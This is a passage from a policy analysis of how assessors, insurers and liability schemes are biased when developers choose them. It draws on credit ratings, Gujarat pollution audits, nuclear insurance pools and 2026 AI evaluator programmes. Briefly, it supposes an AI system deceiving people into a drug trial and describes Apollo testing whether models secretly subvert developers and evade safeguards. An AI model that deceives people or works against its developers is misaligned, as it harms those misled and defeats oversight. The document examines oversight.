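For catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Suppose also that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would receive an extra $20 million, so that the developer paid for the risk of catastrophe too. Courts would have to change their rules to allow this,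 because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness.

Weil's proposal mainly addresses limited liability, and developers would still have to use their own risk estimates to predict the damages. But near misses should be more common than catastrophes, so they could provide some of the feedback that car insurers get from ordinary claims. Weil concedes that the method works poorly if a catastrophe is likely to come without such warnings. Precautions that prevent small accidents may also do little to prevent the largest ones.

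Weil proposes to address the winner's curse directly by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to convince "a more cautious decision-maker", the insurer, or persuade its investors to put up enough capital to go without insurance. But a developer that can choose among several insurers will tend to pick the one least worried about the risk.

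## When the client chooses the assessor

A company can choose the auditor, laboratory or consultancy that reports on its safety, just as it can choose its insurer. If the owner of the fertilizer plant commissions reports from four honest engineering firms and files only the one with the lowest estimate, a regulator who reads it doesn't know about the other three.

If the firms' estimates scatter by a factor of ten, the lowest of four is typically about 1/11 of the true risk. A regulator who knew about the other three reports could correct for this by multiplying the filed estimate by 11. But a regulator who assumed that every owner had commissioned four reports and filed the lowest would be unfair to an owner who commissioned only one.

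A report may contain no sign that the client shopped around for it. In the earlier example, the regulator approves any plant with an estimated risk below 1 in 1,000, and a plant with a true risk of 1 in 100 has a 16 percent chance of passing. An owner who keeps commissioning reports until one passes therefore needs about six on average. Each firm works independently and doesn't know about the earlier failures, so the passing report looks just like one that passed at the first attempt.

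A pass is much weaker evidence of safety when the owner can keep commissioning reports until one passes. Suppose the regulator initially thinks the true chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the owner could commission only one report, a pass makes the lower figure about five times as likely as the higher one. If the owner could commission up to four, a pass makes it only twice as likely. With no limit on the number of reports, a pass is no evidence of safety, because an owner who keeps paying for reports will eventually get one.

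### Why complexity makes shopping worse

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P assess how likely a borrower is to repay. The issuers of securities have paid for these ratings since the 1970s, which gives the agencies a conflict of interest. But upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, so this conflict alone can't explain why ratings became too generous when they did. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that the growing complexity of the securities triggered the change.

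In one model of credit ratings, every agency issues an unbiased forecast of a security's value, but the issuer can collect several ratings and publish only the most favourable. The agencies nearly agree about a simple security, so the issuer gains little by shopping for ratings. They disagree more about a complex security, so the best of several ratings overstates its value by more.

A rough calculation shows why ratings shopping might start suddenly, even if the agencies stay just as honest. Suppose a second rating costs $500,000 and investors take the published rating at face value. The higher of two unbiased valuations is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high. If the agencies' valuations of a security have a standard deviation of $500,000, a second rating adds about $280,000 to the price on average, which is less than it costs. If the standard deviation is $5 million, a second rating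 adds about $2.8 million.

Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many ratings the issuer had requested. But before the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, an issuer that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden.

### Whether the agencies bent their own standards

Agencies that fear losing business may also relax their standards, a practice known as rating catering. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) compares shopping and catering as explanations using collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds divided into slices. The safest slices were paid first and usually had the top rating, AAA.

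The researchers examined 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with AAA slices worth $1.8 trillion. Both Moody's and S&P had rated about 85 percent of these slices by value. Investors accepted a slightly lower yield on CDOs with both ratings, apparently because they suspected that a CDO with one rating had failed to get a second. On a typical CDO, the lower yield saved the issuer about $1.5 million, three times the usual fee for a rating.

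CDOs with two top ratings did worse than those with one. The odds that a CDO with a single top rating broke its terms badly enough to trigger a formal default notice were 28 to 37 percent of the odds for a CDO with two. If agencies had kept to their standards and issuers had merely shopped for ratings, the CDOs with two should have done better.

Griffin and colleagues then collected the agencies' detailed assumptions for 716 CDOs. On average, the two agencies' estimates for the same CDO differed by 30 percent on default probability and 57 percent on default correlation. Yet they almost always agreed on the final rating. Of the money in slices that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96 percent was in slices that both rated AAA.

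Adjustments outside the models helped produce this agreement. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more of a CDO to be AAA than S&P's did, S&P typically went 7 percent above the amount its own model supported. In the reverse case, Moody's went 3.5 percent above its own model's amount. The CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered more downgrades, which suggests that the original models had been closer to the truth, although an agency could have good reasons for an adjustment, such as information that its model left out.

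Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a team at Moody's that rated CDOs, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

The comparison between one and two ratings is less solid than the evidence on adjustments. Only 11 percent of the CDOs had a single rating from Moody's or S&P, and banks may have sought two ratings for their weakest deals. CDOs with two ratings also did worse mainly when they were issued in 2006 and 2007; earlier ones had done about as well as the rest, or slightly better. Benmelech and Dlugosz had earlier found that securities with one rating suffered more downgrades, as the shopping explanation predicts. But they studied the securities inside the CDOs, and their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

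Shopping and catering are hard to separate completely, because agencies have a reason to cater only if issuers can go elsewhere. But the distinction matters for the remedy. Publishing every rating would let investors correct for shopping, though it wouldn't help much against catering, because the hidden ratings would be too generous as well. Investors also couldn't have detected the problem from the spread of the published ratings. The agencies' independent judgements had differed widely, but their published ratings showed almost no disagreement.

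### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules already included safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

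The system still worked badly. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take any. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly read them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions took part for two years. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

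- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

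The researchers also had the same agencies re-check some factories under the old system. At those factories, 29 percent of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where the regulator was unlikely to look closely. Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

About six months after the last audits, factories with the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those without it. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

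Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They did find some evidence, though not from the randomization, that the accuracy payments helped in the second year.

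The false reports in Gujarat were mostly catering, because honest errors would have scattered on both sides of the true reading instead of bunching just below the limit. But random assignment should also prevent shopping. If the owner of the fertilizer plant had to use one engineering firm picked at random, the filed estimate would be right on average, because nobody would have chosen it for being low.

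The part of the package that pays assessors for accuracy would be hard to apply to catastrophic risks, because nobody can measure the true risk. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again a week later, but can't measure whether a plant's yearly chance of exploding is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Similarly, a second team could repeat a test of whether an AI model helps people plan a cyberattack, but couldn't check the resulting estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Random assignment and central payment are easier to copy because they don't require knowing the true risk.

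### Competing private regulators

Some proposals for governing AI would let developers choose their assessor. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Governments would license these regulators and set the results they must achieve, and the regulators would compete to find the best methods.

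*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies would certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. The government could authorize any number of certifiers, which could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball thinks a central government regulator would struggle to adapt quickly enough, and wants different approaches to compete because nobody yet knows which is best.

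That is a real advantage, but developers would have a reason to prefer the certifier most likely to approve them, just as banks preferred lenient rating agencies. AI systems are also complex and poorly understood, so honest certifiers could disagree widely about them. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, this combination of complexity and disagreement gives issuers a reason to shop for the most favorable rating.

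Both proposals rely on the government to keep assessors from competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark would judge private regulators by results. This could work for frequent harms such as fraud, where a lenient regulator's clients would soon have a worse record than others, but a lenient regulator of rare catastrophes could have a perfect record for decades. Ball's plan includes safeguards against what he calls a "race to the bottom", and the government would authorize and oversee the certifiers. But an overseer would face the same lack of evidence unless it examined the certifiers' work directly, as the independent agency did in Gujarat.

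Giving certified developers legal protection makes a mistaken approval more harmful. An unsafe developer that is certified by mistake no longer has to consider the damages it might owe if customers misuse its model, so it has less reason to take care than it would without a certificate. Certification is also voluntary, which limits how strict any certifier can be, because a developer will do without a certificate if it costs more than the legal protection is worth.

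Some rules could limit shopping for certifiers while preserving competition among them. The overseer could require developers to register with one certifier before the assessment begins, publish any refusal, and wait a year before applying to another. This would stop a developer from collecting several verdicts and using the best. A developer could still register with a certifier known to be lenient, so the overseer would also need to repeat a random sample of assessments and withdraw authorization from certifiers whose work proved unreliable.

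### Outside assessors at AI companies in late 2026

AI developers have let outsiders test their models for several years. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. But the developer often controlled what the testers could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation.

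In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

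Other assessors have weaker rights. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and so far only METR is in the top one. In the lowest tier, organizations such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. A company that can block publication could commission several reviews and release only the reassuring ones. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done so, but readers of a published review can't rule it out.

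OpenAI announced its own programme with four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

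Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's plan to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

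| Assessor | Who chooses it | Who can redact | Publication of unfavourable findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in narrow categories agreed beforehand | METR needs no approval |
| SecureBio and others in Anthropic's lowest tier | Anthropic | Anthropic, through its right of approval | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information | Apollo can publish, but needs confirmation or independent proof of what employees tell it |

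These programmes give the companies less opportunity to shop for a favourable assessment than the owner of the fertilizer plant had. Both companies named their assessors in advance, so outsiders would notice if Apollo's two reports never appeared. OpenAI also gave its assessors mostly different questions, so it can't collect four answers to one question and publish the most favourable.

A company can still influence the result by choosing the questions. Apollo will test four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that models haven't tried to do so during internal use. Honest answers would still leave out any danger that nobody was asked to investigate. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale,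 said that the four assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

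It isn't always clear who pays the assessor. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. If the same holds for its teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI, METR has less reason to please the companies it assesses than a rating agency that depends on its clients' fees. But an assessor needs access to do its work, and a company could decline to renew it.

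So far METR has been willing to criticize the companies it reviews. Before it criticized Anthropic's August risk report, it had reviewed the February report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and found that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. The reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, as well as a draft of the company's internal review. A rating agency catering to its client would be unlikely to publish either criticism.

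Anthropic has also restricted its own choice of reviewers. The safety policy it adopted in July 2026 requires it to consult its board about outside reviewers of its risk reports and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of its directors. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and their organizations shouldn't depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days and can't restrict what they write, apart from confidentiality rules. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the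 final decision about whether the risk assessment is adequate.

Another way to prevent shopping is to have one assessor examine every company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went through the same procedure. METR stated that the report's redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. With a common assessor, no company can gain by finding a more lenient one, and readers can compare the results. But if METR's procedure misses a danger at one company, it will probably miss the same danger at the other three.

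The current programmes let assessors share little of what they learn. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to notice when one developer's estimate is much lower than another's.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, will add another group of assessors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The companies will therefore choose their own auditors, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system. The deadline leaves open who may redact the auditors' reports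 and whether unfavourable ones must be published.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are due to have auditors. Until then, each company can choose an auditor partly for the auditor's view of what the standards should be. Because there are only six companies, the government could instead pool their audit fees and assign qualified auditors by lot, though it might have few to choose from.

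## Compulsory insurance, pools and shared liability

An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the damage, whereas an auditor that does so may lose a client. Some scholars therefore want to require companies that could cause a catastrophe to buy insurance against it. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that this would counter the winner's curse among AI developers by turning an uncertain future loss into a definite present cost.

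Suppose the law requires a developer to carry a $2 billion policy, and its model has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would use up the whole policy. The expected claim is $4 million a year. The developer believes the chance is only 1 in 10,000, so it puts the expected claim at $200,000. A safeguard that halves the risk costs $1 million a year. The developer thinks the safeguard is worth only $100,000 a year, so it doesn't buy it. But if an insurer charges $4 million a year without the safeguard and $2 million with it, the developer will buy it to save money, even if it still thinks the danger is tiny.

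A company needs liability insurance only for harm it can be held liable for. The comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law also makes them liable. California has so far relied more on disclosure. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the state's S.B. 53 requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, but doesn't focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million per violation.

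### Shopping for the least cautious insurer

A weakness of compulsory insurance is that the developer still chooses the insurer. If five insurers estimate the same risk independently and their estimates scatter by a factor of ten, the lowest is typically about 1/15 of the truth. The developer in the example could then buy its policy for about $270,000. The safeguard would reduce that premium by only $135,000, so the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard. Its decision would rest on the most optimistic insurer's estimate instead of its own optimistic one. Insurers who understood the winner's curse would raise their prices, but they have few catastrophes to learn from.

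Compulsory insurance can also make buyers less careful about choosing an insurer that can pay claims, because a company that buys insurance only to satisfy the law may just want the cheapest policy. Trout would therefore accept only insurers that an agency such as AM Best rates highly for financial strength. He thinks insurers could otherwise compete by charging too little, though he doesn't expect a large effect, because weak insurers may avoid such an unfamiliar market.

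The largest developers could avoid outside insurers by using a captive, and their own estimates would still set the premium. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for cyber and social media liabilities, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times article. OpenAI had discussed setting one up. Trout would bar captives that insure only their parent company.

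### How American nuclear operators insure

Nuclear operators in the United States have had to carry insurance since the 1950s, in a market with little competition. When the government opened the industry to private companies, utilities largely stayed out because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry liability cover, directed claims to them, and added a government backstop. Insurers pooled their capacity, and the main pool is now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

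Today the victims of a reactor accident would first collect up to $500 million from ANI. The owners of all the country's reactors would then share the rest of the damage, up to a fixed maximum of roughly $165 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Congress added the second layer in 1975, and it is called the retrospective premium because the owners pay it only after an accident.

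The second layer gives every owner a small financial interest in the safety of other companies' reactors. The owner of a single reactor would pay about 1 percent of this layer after an accident, whether at its own plant or a rival's. If the accident were at its own plant, it would probably lose the reactor too.

ANI's nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants. ANI uses their findings to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the regulator's assessments and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private, so the inspectors seem able to tell better plants from worse ones. This doesn't show that premiums are right on average. ANI has passed less of its risk to reinsurers over time, which suggests growing confidence, but after inflation its maximum cover is not much higher than in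 1957.

The pools had been insuring American reactors for more than 20 years when the accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979. They covered that plant and paid the public's claims, which were too small to require contributions from the other owners. It was the worst accident at an American nuclear power station, and it happened even though there was a single price and the insurers had their own money at stake.

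The industry began to police itself more seriously after the accident. It founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Utilities also set up a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which competes with ANI for some types of cover. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, so a utility that left INPO would lose access to NEIL's insurance.

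INPO also has influence beyond insurance. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Reactors seem to have become safer in the 1980s, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so we can't tell from the record how much of the improvement came from insurance.

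### What a pool does to the estimate

In principle, a pool can remove selection bias by setting one price for everyone. Suppose again that five insurers make independent estimates that scatter by a factor of ten. The lowest estimate is less than a tenth of the true risk 58 percent of the time. An estimate from one insurer chosen at random is that low 16 percent of the time, and the geometric mean of all five is that low only about 1 percent of the time. A pool whose members combine their estimates could therefore price the risk much more accurately than a competitive market, unless the estimates share an error.

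But in some pools the lowest bid still sets the price. Brokers in several European countries arrange cover for large risks by choosing a leading insurer and inviting others to take a share on the same terms. *Organizing Insurance Supply for New and Undiversifiable Risks* (Alary, Bobtcheff and Haritchabalet, 2020) compares this kind of pool with separate bids, in which each insurer charges its own price.

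The model has two insurers, neither of which can cover the whole risk. Each makes a private estimate, and the customer has a maximum price. In the pool, the lower bidder becomes the leader and covers as much of the risk as it can. The other insurer sees the leader's price and decides whether to cover the rest at that price, even if it didn't bid. With separate bids, each insurer has to honour its own bid and can't join later.

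For example, suppose each insurer's survey puts the yearly chance of a loss somewhere between 0 and 10 percent, with every figure equally likely, and the best estimate is the average of the two surveys. Each insurer can cover three quarters of the risk, and the customer will pay at most 5 percent of the sum insured. The model's formulas then give these results:

| Results of the two surveys | Pool | Separate bids |
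| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 7% | Full cover at 4.5% | Three quarters covered at 4.5% |
| 1% and 9% | Three quarters covered at 4.5% | Three quarters covered at 4.5% |
| 3.5% and 3.5% | No cover | Full cover at about 5% |

The pool provides more cover in the first case because the other insurer joins after seeing the leader's low bid. It would have stayed out based on its own survey alone, but it infers from the bid that the leader found little danger. The best estimate is therefore 4 percent, and the price is high enough. In the second case the best estimate is 5 percent, so the other insurer stays out and the leader suffers the winner's curse.

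In the third case both insurers are fairly pessimistic. An insurer in the pool bids only if its own survey estimate is below 3.3 percent, partly because it can wait for the other to go first. With separate bids it will bid up to 3.9 percent, because it would still collect its own price even if it were the higher bidder.

Alary and colleagues conclude that a regulator who wants as much cover as possible for a completely new risk should favour the pool when customers won't pay much or when each insurer can cover most of the risk. Compulsory insurance in effect raises the price customers will accept. In the model, this increases both the pool's cover and its premiums, and strengthens the case for separate bids.

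The insurers in the model allow for the winner's curse. If a real leader failed to do so, its low bid could mislead the other insurer into joining at a price too low for both. ANI avoids this problem because operators don't choose the pool's price by collecting bids from its members.

### Cover for AI risks in 2026

Compulsory insurance works only if someone sells the cover, and in 2026 insurers offered AI developers far less than a catastrophe could cost. Munich Re sold a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody offered that much.

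OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, but another person quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* said the figure was much lower. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 registration statement that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

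Businesses that use AI often have some cover without knowing it. The broker Aon estimated that more than 90 percent of insured AI risks fell under policies that neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. Insurers are now changing these policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims from general liability policies. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion goes further, applying to claims arising from any person's use, deployment or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

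By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. But filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes insurers' use of the exclusions so far as limited. The broker Marsh wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a step backwards and that it would advise clients to look for other insurers.

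Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports. But the limit for AI claims can be low, such as $500,000 under a $5 million policy. Cyber insurers also usually assume that an intruder caused the loss, so they may not pay when a company's own AI agent deletes its data. Some dedicated AI policies exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain.

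Some insurers also exclude losses from a single AI failure that affects many customers. An Aon executive said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims from the same AI provider's mistake. This concern is about correlated losses rather than the winner's curse. Insurers may also be avoiding these risks because they know how poor their estimates are, but we can't tell from the exclusions alone which concern matters more.

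A small policy can still help a developer reassure investors and regulators, because it suggests that an outsider has examined the risk. Insurers often simulate how an AI system behaves before they cover it, which is a kind of audit. But a developer can shop around for a favorable audit, and an insurer with $50 million at stake has little reason to study an accident that would cost $50 billion.

### Two mandates for AI developers

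Trout compares two ways to require insurance from AI developers and prefers the narrower one.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and companies that deploy AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
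| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for dangers such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred if they insure only their parent |
| Insurer's financial strength | No special requirement | High rating required |
| Likely sellers | Several competing insurers | One specialized insurer |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for customers and claims data. They might sell cheap policies, wait to see what went wrong, and then adjust their prices. That can work for small accidents, but the largest developers would insure themselves through captives, and other insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could. Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would have to study the danger before its first claim.

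The narrow mandate might leave developers unable to find insurance. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. He suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers don't. He expects the mutual to be cheaper than the pool and to do more to prevent accidents.

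Either arrangement would probably leave one seller, so developers couldn't shop for a low estimate. In a mutual, unlike a captive, each member would also pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to object if a reckless member paid too little. But all the members would save money if the mutual underestimated the whole industry's risk. Trout proposes borrowing engineers from the developers for their expertise, but these engineers could bring their employers' shared errors with them.

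A single seller can charge too much. At 6 to 10 percent of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, at least 30 times the expected claim if the true risk is 1 in 500. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. To address this, Trout proposes regulating premiums or using a mutual, which returns its surplus to its members. Overcharging matters less for safety than undercharging, as long as the insurer still rewards developers for reducing the risk.

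A monopoly insurer also has more reason to pay for safety research because it keeps the benefit, whereas an insurer with competitors may lose its newly safer customers to one that offers a lower price. Under negligence, however, courts often judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry, so a monopolist could reduce its claims by keeping safety standards low. Trout favours strict liability partly for this reason.

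Limits on cover are harder to overcome. Trout thinks no company could buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. A 1 in 500 annual chance of a $200 billion catastrophe means an expected loss of $400 million a year, but the expected annual claim on a $2 billion policy is only $4 million. To keep premiums affordable, Trout would also cap the developer's liability, though well above what the developer could pay. He doubts a cap much above $200 billion would make developers take more care. Compulsory insurance could still prevent larger disasters if the same precautions work against small and large ones.

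Insurance can also create moral hazard. The effect should be small for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets and a $2 billion policy, since the company still has to pay for everything above the limit, but it could be larger for a start-up. An insurer can respond with deductibles, inspections and safety conditions, while a compensation fund that charges everyone the same rate has none of these tools. Trout's example is the American fund for oil spills, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel.

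The history of cyber insurance is a reason to doubt that insurers would use these tools well. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw on it to argue that making developers pay for harm may not be the best way to promote AI safety. They expect that insurers will find it very hard to price a particular developer's risk and will rely on easily checked facts, such as its size and the industries that use its products. Two developers that matched on these facts would then pay similar premiums even if one was much more careful. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed the means to check customers' security well enough to make them safer.

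Trout replies that insurers can require precautions they can't price, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium based on size would make it more expensive to deploy AI widely, which would help if developers are deploying too much too soon. But it would correct only the optimism developers share. It would do little about the developer that most underestimates its own danger, where selection bias does the most harm.

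### Shared residual liability

Developers could also insure one another without an insurance company. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on the state guaranty funds for failed insurers.

Ramakrishnan's example shows how shared liability could change incentives. The developer with $5 billion in assets wouldn't spend an extra $40 million to cut the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, because that would reduce its expected payments by only $25 million. If four other developers had to split the remaining $195 billion equally, the extra precautions would save each of them about $244 million in expected payments, so any one of them would gain by paying the $40 million itself.

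This could even reverse the selection bias. If cautious developers share the cost of the most optimistic one's mistakes, the developer that sees the greatest danger has the strongest reason to demand precautions or pay for them. However, that developer would need to know enough about its rival's model to judge the risk, and rivals have reasons to keep that information secret. The plan also needs developers with enough money. If the other four also had only $5 billion each, the precautions would save each of them just $25 million, and at least two would have to share the cost.

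Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on outside audits or forming a mutual. Large American law firms already insure themselves through mutuals, even though they compete for clients. Safety agreements between competitors could raise antitrust concerns, so Friedman suggests an explicit legal exemption. The exemption would need limits, because companies could use safety rules to hold back a new rival.

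Moral hazard is again an objection. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before the others pay anything, so that it bears as much of the loss as it would under ordinary liability law. In the American nuclear scheme, by contrast, owners owe the second layer the same amount per reactor, whether or not their own reactor caused the disaster. Friedman would allow exceptions if a developer's bankruptcy might itself be dangerous, for example because a less careful company could buy its technology. The rescued developer might then have to repay the others over time.

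The formula for dividing the cost may be a weaker part of Friedman's proposal. Friedman wants riskier developers to pay more, and suggests estimating their risk from their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. These figures measure a developer's size rather than how careful it is. Friedman takes state funds as a model, and Harrington and Danzon found signs of moral hazard among insurers when those funds didn't charge riskier companies more.

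### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide cover that insurance companies don't by buying catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive high yearly payments. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which then pays for the damage. Because the money is already in the fund, the developer's cover doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

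AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI developers. It assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the fund per year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty, so developers would pay 10 to 14 percent a year in total. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests that the cover might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

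An optimistic developer would find these bonds very expensive, since it would pay at least five times the assumed expected loss. The developers that most underestimate the danger would therefore be the least likely to buy them voluntarily. The article suggests that regulators could make the bonds compulsory.

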